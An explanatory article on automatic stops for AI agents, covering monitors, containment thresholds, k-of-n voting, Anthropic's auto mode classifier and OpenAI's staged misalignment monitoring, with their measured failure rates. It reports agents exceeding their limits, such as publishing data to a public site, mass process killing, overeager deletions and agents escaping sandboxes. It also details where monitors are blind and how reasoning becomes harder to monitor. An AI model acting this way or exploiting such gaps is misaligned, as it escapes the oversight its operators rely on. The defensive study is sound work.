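# Automatic stops in layered AI systems: preventive interrupts, containment thresholds and how they fail

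## The parts of an automatic stop

An automatic stop is a mechanism that halts a machine or program when a measured condition indicates danger, without waiting for a person to notice. Nuclear reactors and factory machines have had them for decades, and software developers now build them for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that other software connects to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages over many steps with little human input.

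An AI agent consists of a model and the parts around it: tools, sub-agents that the model starts for parts of a job, filters on inputs and outputs, permissions that determine which systems it can reach, and staff who receive the alarms. A stop can be placed at any of these points. A *preventive interrupt* is an automatic stop that acts before an action takes effect. A stop that acts after harm has occurred can still limit further harm, but it can't undo the harm already done.

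### One command, three broken rules

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a test database. The company's production database, which holds the live customer records, has a similar name, and the agent has working credentials for both. About forty steps into the job, the agent writes a single command to copy the production customer table to an address outside the company and then delete the table. This command breaks three company rules, which forbid agents to delete production data, send customer data outside the company, or touch any system that the task does not name.

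Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the company's agent, Claude, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check caught the actions in both sessions before they ran. Anthropic also grades harm from 0 to 10 in the article, with deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code as an example of a 10.

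### From the first look to the restart

Stopping the command takes five steps: observe, decide, halt, hold in a safe state, restart.

To observe, the system needs a *monitor*, a component that reads an agent's inputs, actions, reasoning or internal signals and scores them for danger. The monitor must receive the command before it reaches the database, along with enough context to judge it. Some monitors read one command at a time, while others read the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of the agent's steps in one task. The trajectory is important here because the text of the command may not show which database it will affect, but the developer wrote "test" in the request forty steps earlier.

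The system needs a rule that turns the monitor's observations into a yes-or-no decision. The simplest is a *tripwire*, a condition that should never occur in normal work and that triggers a stop or an alarm when it does, such as a test job opening a connection to the production database. Most conditions are less clear-cut, so the monitor returns a score and somebody has to choose the *containment threshold*, the score, count or rule combination at which the system blocks, pauses or isolates. If the company runs one check for each of its three rules, it can also use a *k-of-n rule*, which stops the action when at least k of n checks report a violation. A single report is enough to stop a command when k = 1, but when k = 3 the command runs if any one of the checks misses it.

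Any rule will make two kinds of mistake. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the system stops. The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Because the two rates have different denominators, a check that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a company's agents issue 10,000 harmless commands and 10 dangerous ones in a week. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the system stops 100 harmless commands and 9 dangerous ones, and lets 1 dangerous command run. Staff see 109 alarms, of which 100 are false.

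To halt an action, the system needs control over whatever is carrying it out. Refusing a command that has not started is easy, but if the agent has already handed a copying job to a sub-agent or a background process, freezing the model does not stop the copying.

Holding needs a *safe state*, a condition the designers chose in advance because the system can stay in it without further harm. Simply stopping may not be enough. A reactor that has just shut down after a long run still gives off about 7% of its former power as heat, so it needs continued cooling. A half-finished database job can leave tables locked or records inconsistent, so the safe state in the example might be to undo the unfinished changes, freeze the session and keep its log.

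The restart needs evidence that the cause is gone, and someone with the authority to accept that evidence. If the developer clicks "continue" while the two databases still have easily confused names, the agent may well write the same command again.

A check can also time out, lose its server or return a garbled answer. To *fail closed* is to block the action when this happens, and to *fail open* is to let it run. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, denies an action if a check that runs on a remote server gives no verdict. OpenAI's Guardrails, a library of ready-made checks, had the opposite default as of October 2025. If a check crashed, it reported no violation and the run continued, unless the developer had turned on a strict mode that raised an error. OpenAI called this default "fail-safe", though safety engineers would use that term for failing closed.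 Failing closed means that the agent stops working whenever the check does, but this seems worth accepting for a check on customer data.

Designers stack checks because any single one can fail. A *layer* is one of several safeguards that the same action must pass or that monitor the same activity. The database's own permissions are a layer, and so is a check on outgoing traffic. Stacking helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different occasions. If all three checks in the example rely on the same out-of-date list, which marks the table as test data, then the deletion looks permitted, the copy looks harmless and the task appears to have been followed. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or blind spot disables several layers together.

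### Waiting for the verdict

A *gate* is a monitor that must return its result before the action can run. Other monitors check the same material during or after the action and can only report on it.

Speed is the reason to use anything other than a gate. OpenAI's developer guide recommends a blocking check when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and a parallel check when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. OpenAI's agent toolkit also lets developers attach checks to a single tool, either before the call, when the check can reject it, or after the tool has run.

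If the check takes two seconds and the command takes one, using the check as a gate makes the developer wait two seconds. If they run in parallel, the verdict arrives one second after the table has been deleted. A backup may restore the table, but the copy at the outside address can't be retrieved, so a late verdict is of very little use for that half of the command.

One component can do both jobs. In Claude Code, the classifier that holds up a sub-agent's riskier commands also reviews the sub-agent's finished work. According to Anthropic, if the classifier flags that work, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a security warning at the top.

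Reporting monitors are more useful against harm that builds slowly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the arrangement OpenAI adopted after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A 30-minute review is quick enough for an attack like that one, but too slow to stop a command that takes a second.

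### How much to stop

Halting can mean anything from refusing one command to switching off every agent a company runs.

| Size of stop | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | The command does not run, and the agent carries on with the job | The agent can try another route to the same end |
| Pause a session | The agent takes no further step until someone lets it continue | Background processes, and the agent's other sessions |
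| Revoke an agent's access | Its database and network credentials stop working everywhere | Data that has already left, and agents with other credentials |
| Shut down a fleet | All the company's agents stop | The work that depended on them stops too |

An *emergency stop* is a command, from a person or a machine, that halts a whole session, agent or service at once. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. MuleSoft claims the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it.

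Denying a single action is the least disruptive choice and is often enough, but it assumes the agent won't try another harmful action instead. In Anthropic's code-sharing incident, the agent published the report to get around a failed upload, so a system that can only refuse single commands may have to refuse a series of them. Revoking access ends the series, provided the agent has its own identity. If it uses the developer's login, revoking access also locks out the developer. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialist Jim Sherlock recommends separate identities with task-specific permissions, and credentials that expire after a set time. An expiring credential stops the agent even if no monitor has detected a problem.

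The argument for a fleet-wide stop is that agents share faults. If a misleading configuration file led one agent to the production table, every other agent that reads the file could make the same mistake. But the same IT Brew article points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and that it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can order one. Strong AI systems also run across many machines, so switching off one machine would not stop them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would nonetheless require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means of halting them.

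### From reactor trips to coding agents

Most of these ideas are older than AI agents. *Scram*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary, defines a scram or "reactor trip" as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, either automatically or by the operator. The word goes back to the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, whose wiring diagram had a line labelled "SCRAM". In one later design, electromagnets hold the rods up. This design fails closed, because gravity drops the rods into the core if the power is cut.

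The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes similar distinctions, treating normal, operational and emergency stops under separate headings. It requires a remotely controlled mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

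Software engineers adopted the *circuit breaker*, software that cuts off a component after too many failures or violations and later tests whether to reconnect it, from Nygard's *Release It!* (2007). It was designed to deal with hung remote services rather than dangerous actions. When a remote service hangs, the programs that call it pile up waiting, run out of resources and fail too. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) gives sample code in which a wrapper around the call counts failures and, after five in a row, refuses further calls without trying them. Fowler adds that operations staff should be able to trip or reset the breaker by hand. For an AI agent, the breaker has to count blocked attempts. If it counted completed deletions, a breaker with Fowler's threshold would trip only after the fifth table had been deleted. The word "closed" can be confusing, because a "closed" breaker lets calls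 through while a check that "fails closed" blocks them.

The idea of a tripwire came to AI safety from philosophy, where Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists it among the ways to limit what a very capable AI can do. In KatjaGrace's summary, *Superintelligence 13*, developers test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if its behaviour, its abilities or the content it holds crosses some boundary. They may also set out bait, a "honey pot", to get a bad system to reveal itself. To KatjaGrace, tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous AI, without providing a way to use one safely. LessWrong's *Tripwire* uses the term in Bostrom's sense, for a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically.

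In everyday software, "tripwire" has a more ordinary meaning. In OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a tripwire is what a check triggers when it finds a violation, and by default it blocks execution. It isn't secret, and the stakes can be very low. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide triggers one on a request for help with maths homework. Policy writers use the term differently. For the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a tripwire is a level of model capability that triggers a commitment the developer made beforehand. This kind of tripwire bears on whether a company should keep developing or releasing a model, and would not detect the deletion of a database table.

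The argument for making such stops automatic also predates today's agents. *The "big red button" is too late* argued that people might not push an emergency button in time, and that continually testing a system's behaviour would work better. Coding agents still relied on people at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the earlier default, in which users had to approve every file write and shell command. In August 2026, a preventive interrupt that Anthropic calls auto mode, which automatically checks each riskier action, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company later extended that default to its other plans.

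*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses "circuit breaker" for something different, a training method. It uses one set of texts with harmful outputs and another with ordinary ones. Training pushes the model's internal representations of the harmful set towards a right angle with the original ones (a cosine similarity of zero) and keeps those of the ordinary set close to where they were. If the model later begins a harmful answer, this training disrupts the process that would have completed it, and the model refuses or produces incoherent text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, complied with an average of 38.1% of harmful requests before this training and 3.8% after it, across ten test conditions, nine of which were attacks. The method works entirely inside the model and doesn't count violations, revoke access or restart sessions. It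 is also unclear whether it would help with the customer table, since a command that deletes a production table can look exactly like one that deletes a test table.

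## Where checks are placed in an AI agent, and what each can see

A check's position largely determines whether it can tell a test table from a production one. Developers put checks in four main positions, and each gives the check different information.

| Position | What the check has to go on | What it lacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on what the agent reads | Text of files, web pages and tool results | What the agent will do next | One scan per result |
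| Gate on each tool call | The command, and usually the user's request | Facts about the systems that the command will affect | One verdict before each risky action |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | Numbers the model computes for every token | Facts that the model itself has wrong | Almost none |
| Network and permission limits | Destination, file path, credential | The purpose of the action | Almost none, unless a person must approve |

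### From the agent's reading to the network

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of it may contain instructions that an outsider planted to redirect the agent. This is called *prompt injection*. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode uses a probe to scan files, web pages and command output for injections before they enter the agent's context. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning and lets the content through, so the protection depends on how the agent responds to the warning. The probe also can't catch dangerous actions that have causes other than planted text. Anthropic lists several, including too much initiative, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, and a goal of the model's own (which the company says it does not currently see in practice).

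It is hard to tell how much the filter adds, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the test attacks without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, the difference is about two attacks in 2,160. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

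A gate on tool calls examines what the agent is about to do, so it can catch a harmful action whatever the cause, but the action has to wait for the check. OpenAI reduces the number of waits by putting its gate at the edge of a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing that edge. This changes who reviews requests to go beyond the file and network limits, but not the limits themselves. Actions that stay inside the sandbox don't need the reviewer's approval, which is fine as long as the sandbox contains nothing important to the company.

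Developers can also train a small classifier, called an *activation probe*, on the numbers a model computes as it produces each token (a word or a piece of one). *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes those numbers anyway, whereas a separate monitor of comparable ability can double it. A probe can flag a command before the model has finished writing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models collect a reward without doing the intended task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. It is probably harder to detect a simple mix-up, such as an agent mistaking the production table for the test one, because the model's internal activity may look like that of any routine deletion. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't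 add its own probes, since it receives only the model's text.

Limits outside the model restrict what an agent can do without relying on a judgment of the agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its coding agent, Codex, that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In the customer-table example, this policy would stop the copy to the outside address, but stopping the deletion would require a restricted database credential. Companies that use auto mode often keep such limits underneath it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban recursive deletions outright in their settings, and that the software company Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy with its own guards.

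An agent can't get past a fixed limit by persuasion, but it may find a flaw in the software that enforces the limit. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 and got out of a test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the redesign that followed, which is meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet.

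### Three tiers in auto mode

Anthropic has published the most detail about a working gate. Its auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and uses the classifier for only one.

Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So does anything the user's own rules allow, but auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for script interpreters that have nearly the same effect. If auto mode had left these rules in force, the classifier would never have received the most dangerous commands from almost half of those users.

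The middle tier covers writing and editing files inside the project folder. These actions also skip the classifier, because the developer can review them through version control, which keeps a history of every change. The classifier checks everything else: shell commands, web requests, external tools, new sub-agents, and file operations outside the project. It would check the command that copies and deletes the customer table.

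At the launch in March 2026, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general language models. Its long prompt instructs it to judge an action by its real effect, not its wording. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the line counts as one action, so the copy and the deletion would get a single verdict.

The classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. The same comparison worked in a later case, when someone asked for read-only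 access to billing and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

The verdict takes one or two stages. A fast filter reads the material and produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the fast filter's reading. The average wait for an action in this tier is

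average wait = t_fast + f × t_reasoning

where f is the share of actions that the fast filter flags. Anthropic's article gives no times in seconds, but suppose the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the reasoning takes 4. The filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so the average wait for a harmless action is 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.64 seconds. If the classifier reasoned about every action, each would wait 4 seconds.

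The session continues after a denial. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. The session goes to a person only after repeated denials.

### What Anthropic withholds from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out all of the agent's prose and all tool results.

Removing the prose prevents the agent from arguing its case. A line such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could persuade the classifier to allow something it would otherwise block. Removing tool results protects against prompt injection. Planted instructions arrive in tool results, so a classifier that never reads them is much harder to hijack. The classifier often doesn't need them either. An attempt to send passwords to an outside address is reason enough to refuse, whichever file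 prompted it.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of real overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript gives the agent more room to frame its actions in its own way. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

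The classifier has no record of where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The same problem arises with the customer table. The classifier sees the developer's word "test" in the user's messages and the database's name in the command, but not the configuration file that identifies the live database, because that file reached the agent as a tool result. With two similar names, the classifier would have to guess which database is live.

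Because the gate ignores the agent's reasoning, it also complements monitors that read that reasoning. The gate can stop a harmful command even when the model hides its intentions. If the command looks harmless but the written reasoning shows a bad purpose, only a monitor that reads the reasoning will catch it.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Any check that relies on the user's words can fail inside a sub-agent, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and every task looks authorised. If the coding agent told a sub-agent to delete the customer table, a classifier monitoring only the sub-agent would treat the deletion as the user's request.

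Auto mode runs the classifier before the main agent hands a job to a sub-agent, while the classifier can still compare the job with what the user wrote and refuse the hand-over. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same tiers. The review of the finished work can only add a warning. It covers the sub-agent's full history of actions, because something the sub-agent read midway may have redirected it.

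### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 results cover three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

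Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which makes it a k-of-n rule with k = n = 2. Adding the reasoning stage to the filter can therefore only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate. Anthropic's figures let us calculate how often the reasoning stage clears an action that the filter flagged.

Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the filter flags 850 and the full system blocks 40. The reasoning stage clears the other 810, about 95% of those flagged.

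The filter catches 93.4% of real overeager actions, and the full system catches 83%. The reasoning stage therefore wrongly clears about 11% of the actions the filter rightly flagged (10.4 / 93.4). In the synthetic set, it wrongly clears about 4% (3.9 / 98.2).

So the reasoning stage removes nearly all of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. The instruction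 "Tidy the test database" could cause the same error, since tidying a database often involves deleting tables.

This explanation fits the gap between 11% and 4%. An overeager action is usually related to a genuine request that partly covers it, while an invented case of data theft has less to justify it. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

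These are the developer's own figures, and the most important one, the 17% miss rate, comes from only 52 cases. That is about 9 misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% derived above depends on five or six actions. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those. The false-positive rate is much more reliable, at least for Anthropic's own staff.

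Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. But few of the 1,053 paid testers in its later study caught the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include changes to the customer table.

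### The changes of August 2026

By August 2026 Anthropic had restored some of the context the classifier lacked. Before the agent publishes code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code ends up. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository. These are facts about the environment, so the classifier gets them without relying on the agent's account.

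Anthropic also added *hard denials*. The classifier is now supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules. The classifier most often goes wrong in judging whether the user consented, and a hard denial applies regardless of consent. In the customer-table example, it should stop the copy even if the classifier misreads the developer's request. A ban on all deletions would block a good deal of ordinary work, because users often have legitimate reasons to ask for them.

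Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, using synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two sets of attacks combined, one that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and one that Anthropic never received. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. With a starting miss rate of 12%, this would give 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use. The 7% also doesn't replace the 17%, because the two test sets contain different kinds of action.

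Evidence from customers is harder to interpret. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts from one Gusto team since mid-May contained a denial, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial in a session of n harmless actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which reaches 10% at about 26 actions. Long coding sessions can easily contain more than that. The share of sessions with a denial is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is useful unless someone also checks whether the denials were right.

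In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. The published error rates are for Claude Code only.

### OpenAI's staged monitoring

In the system OpenAI described in August 2026 for monitoring its own training and testing, activation probes inside the model check every token it produces. Anything they flag goes to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's tool actions, its available written reasoning and the whole trajectory. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra,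 the requirement covers every use with tools.

Both companies first run a check that uses little compute, then run a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. The main difference is that auto mode holds the action until the classifier returns a result, while OpenAI's system lets the action run and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern.

In the July incident, where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were running mattered more than how they were designed. They were not switched on in the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

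Whenever the first check is one that uses little compute, the later checks never receive what it misses. No later check reasons about an action that passes auto mode's fast filter, however dangerous the action is. OpenAI has since dealt with part of this problem. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, sets out four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises as follows.

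- Layer 0 consists of the activation probes. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read earlier transcripts and run code in isolation to test what happened. One version looks for security breaches and another for behaviour worth studying.
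- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample would catch only one in twenty isolated incidents that the probes miss. It is more useful against repeated misbehaviour. If the probes miss 14 separate episodes and each has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The sample also lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. It needs that estimate because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, as Diario TI reports. Training runs for the most advanced models and OpenAI's internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. A single turn can last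 a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Layer 3 fills a gap in auto mode. A transcript contains the agent's commands and their output, but a network log separately records which machines actually communicated.

The October system also reacts faster. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to have no connection. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The September incident is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, in which the new system raised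 an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. OpenAI ran that test itself, on an incident it already knew about, and nobody outside the company has published a validation.

OpenAI has a reason besides speed for not using these monitors as a gate during training. If a flag lowered the model's reward, the model could learn to hide its misconduct, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged sample.

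OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a different arrangement for customers, in which classifiers check the released model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex users may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long-running tasks, but the announcement gives no false-positive rate.

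The miss rate is also unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic for an earlier monitor of its internal coding agents, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Checks that read a model's reasoning may also be getting less useful. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, although OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to try.

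Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the only outside examination of OpenAI's monitoring system so far, a pilot in July and August 2026. They found gaps that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

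## Combining several violated rules into one decision

Suppose the company with the customer table runs three checks on every command, one for each of its rules. The first reports that the command deletes production data, and the second that it would send customer data outside the company. The third, which compares the command with the task, reports nothing. Software has to combine these results into one decision to run or stop the command.

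The system can stop a command when any check reports a violation, when at least k of n checks do, or only when all of them do. It can also give each rule a weight and add up the weights of the violated rules, or rank the rules so that nothing can outweigh the most important ones. If two of three checks report a violation, the "any" and 2-of-3 methods stop the command, but the "all" method lets it run.

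### Counting the reports

Suppose each of n checks misses a dangerous action with probability m and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability f. All the percentages below assume that the checks' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Checks that share a model or a data source often violate this assumption.

A k-of-n rule misses a dangerous action when fewer than k checks report it, and wrongly stops a harmless one when k or more checks flag it:

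miss rate = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to k − 1

false-positive rate = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of n. When k = 1 ("any"), the miss rate is mⁿ and the false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When k = n ("all"), they are 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ and fⁿ, respectively. For 2-of-3, the miss rate is 3m²(1 − m) + m³ and the false-positive rate is 3f²(1 − f) + f³.

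The table uses m = 0.1 and f = 0.01, and the same week as before, with 10,000 harmless commands and 10 dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Misses per week | False stops per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Any of 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% | 0.01 | 297 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.28 | 3 |
| All 3 | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 2.71 | 0.01 |

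Stopping when at least two of three checks fire produces fewer misses and fewer false stops than relying on a single check. Lowering the threshold to any one check prevents another 0.27 misses a week but adds 294 false stops, so it is worthwhile only if one miss does more damage than about 1,090 false stops. That could easily be true of a leaked customer table, but not of most commands a coding agent runs.

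The company's three checks look for different dangers, but these figures assume that they all look for the same one. Suppose the task names a database, and the agent copies its customer table to an outside address without deleting anything. This breaks only one rule, so only one check should report it. "Any" now misses 9.8% of such commands, 2-of-3 misses 98.2%, and "all" misses 99.99%. Under 2-of-3, the command is stopped only if another check raises a false alarm at the same time. Requiring agreement between checks for different rules lets through nearly every action that breaks just one rule, however serious the violation.

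### How reactors and factories vote

Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by counting votes separately for each measurement. The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, a 2001 document from the US nuclear regulator, describes a reactor with four separate channels for each quantity that can cause a trip. The reactor trips when two of the four channels pass the limit for any one quantity. A low steam-pressure reading in one channel and a low coolant-flow reading in another do not trip it.

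The company could copy this design by running three checks for each rule and stopping the command when at least two of them report a violation of the same rule. With the same error rates, the system would miss about 2.8% of commands that break one rule and wrongly stop 0.09% of harmless ones. This would require nine checks per command instead of three.

Process plants such as refineries face the same trade-off with sensors and valves. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide to automatic shutdown systems by the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives illustrative figures.

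| Arrangement | Chance of no trip when one is needed | Unneeded trips, compared with one device |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.14% | 2 times as many |
| 2-of-2 | 6.6% | about 1,550 times fewer |
| 2-of-3 | 0.43% | about 520 times fewer |

Adding a second device reduces one kind of error but doubles the other. Adding a third and requiring any two to agree reduces both, so this 2-of-3 arrangement is popular in plants that need high safety and must avoid frequent unneeded shutdowns. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes it as common in the process industry. Kenexis still recommends a single device where one meets the targets, because it is the cheapest to buy and the easiest to maintain.

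The fourth channel in a reactor lets staff take one channel out for maintenance and still have 2-of-3, so that no single further failure can cause a trip or prevent one. It also helps when the same sensor serves both the controls and the protection system. In the Westinghouse report *Justification for a Technical Specification Action*, Andrachek, Andre and colleagues (2011) explain that three channels are enough for a measurement used only for protection. If the measurement also feeds the controls, one bad sensor can push the reactor towards danger and disable a protective channel at the same time. If another channel then failed, a three-channel system would have only one working channel, too few for a trip, but a four-channel system would still have the two it needs.

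AI agents can have the same problem. If the coding agent and one of the checks both read a configuration file to find out which database is live, an error in that file can both cause the dangerous command and keep the check from catching it.

### When a check gives no answer

When a check crashes or times out under a 2-of-3 rule, the result depends on how the software counts the missing vote.

| State of the 2-of-3 rule | Effective rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
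|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks answer | 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Missing vote counts as a violation | 1-of-2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| Missing vote counts as no violation | 2-of-2 | 19% | 0.01% |

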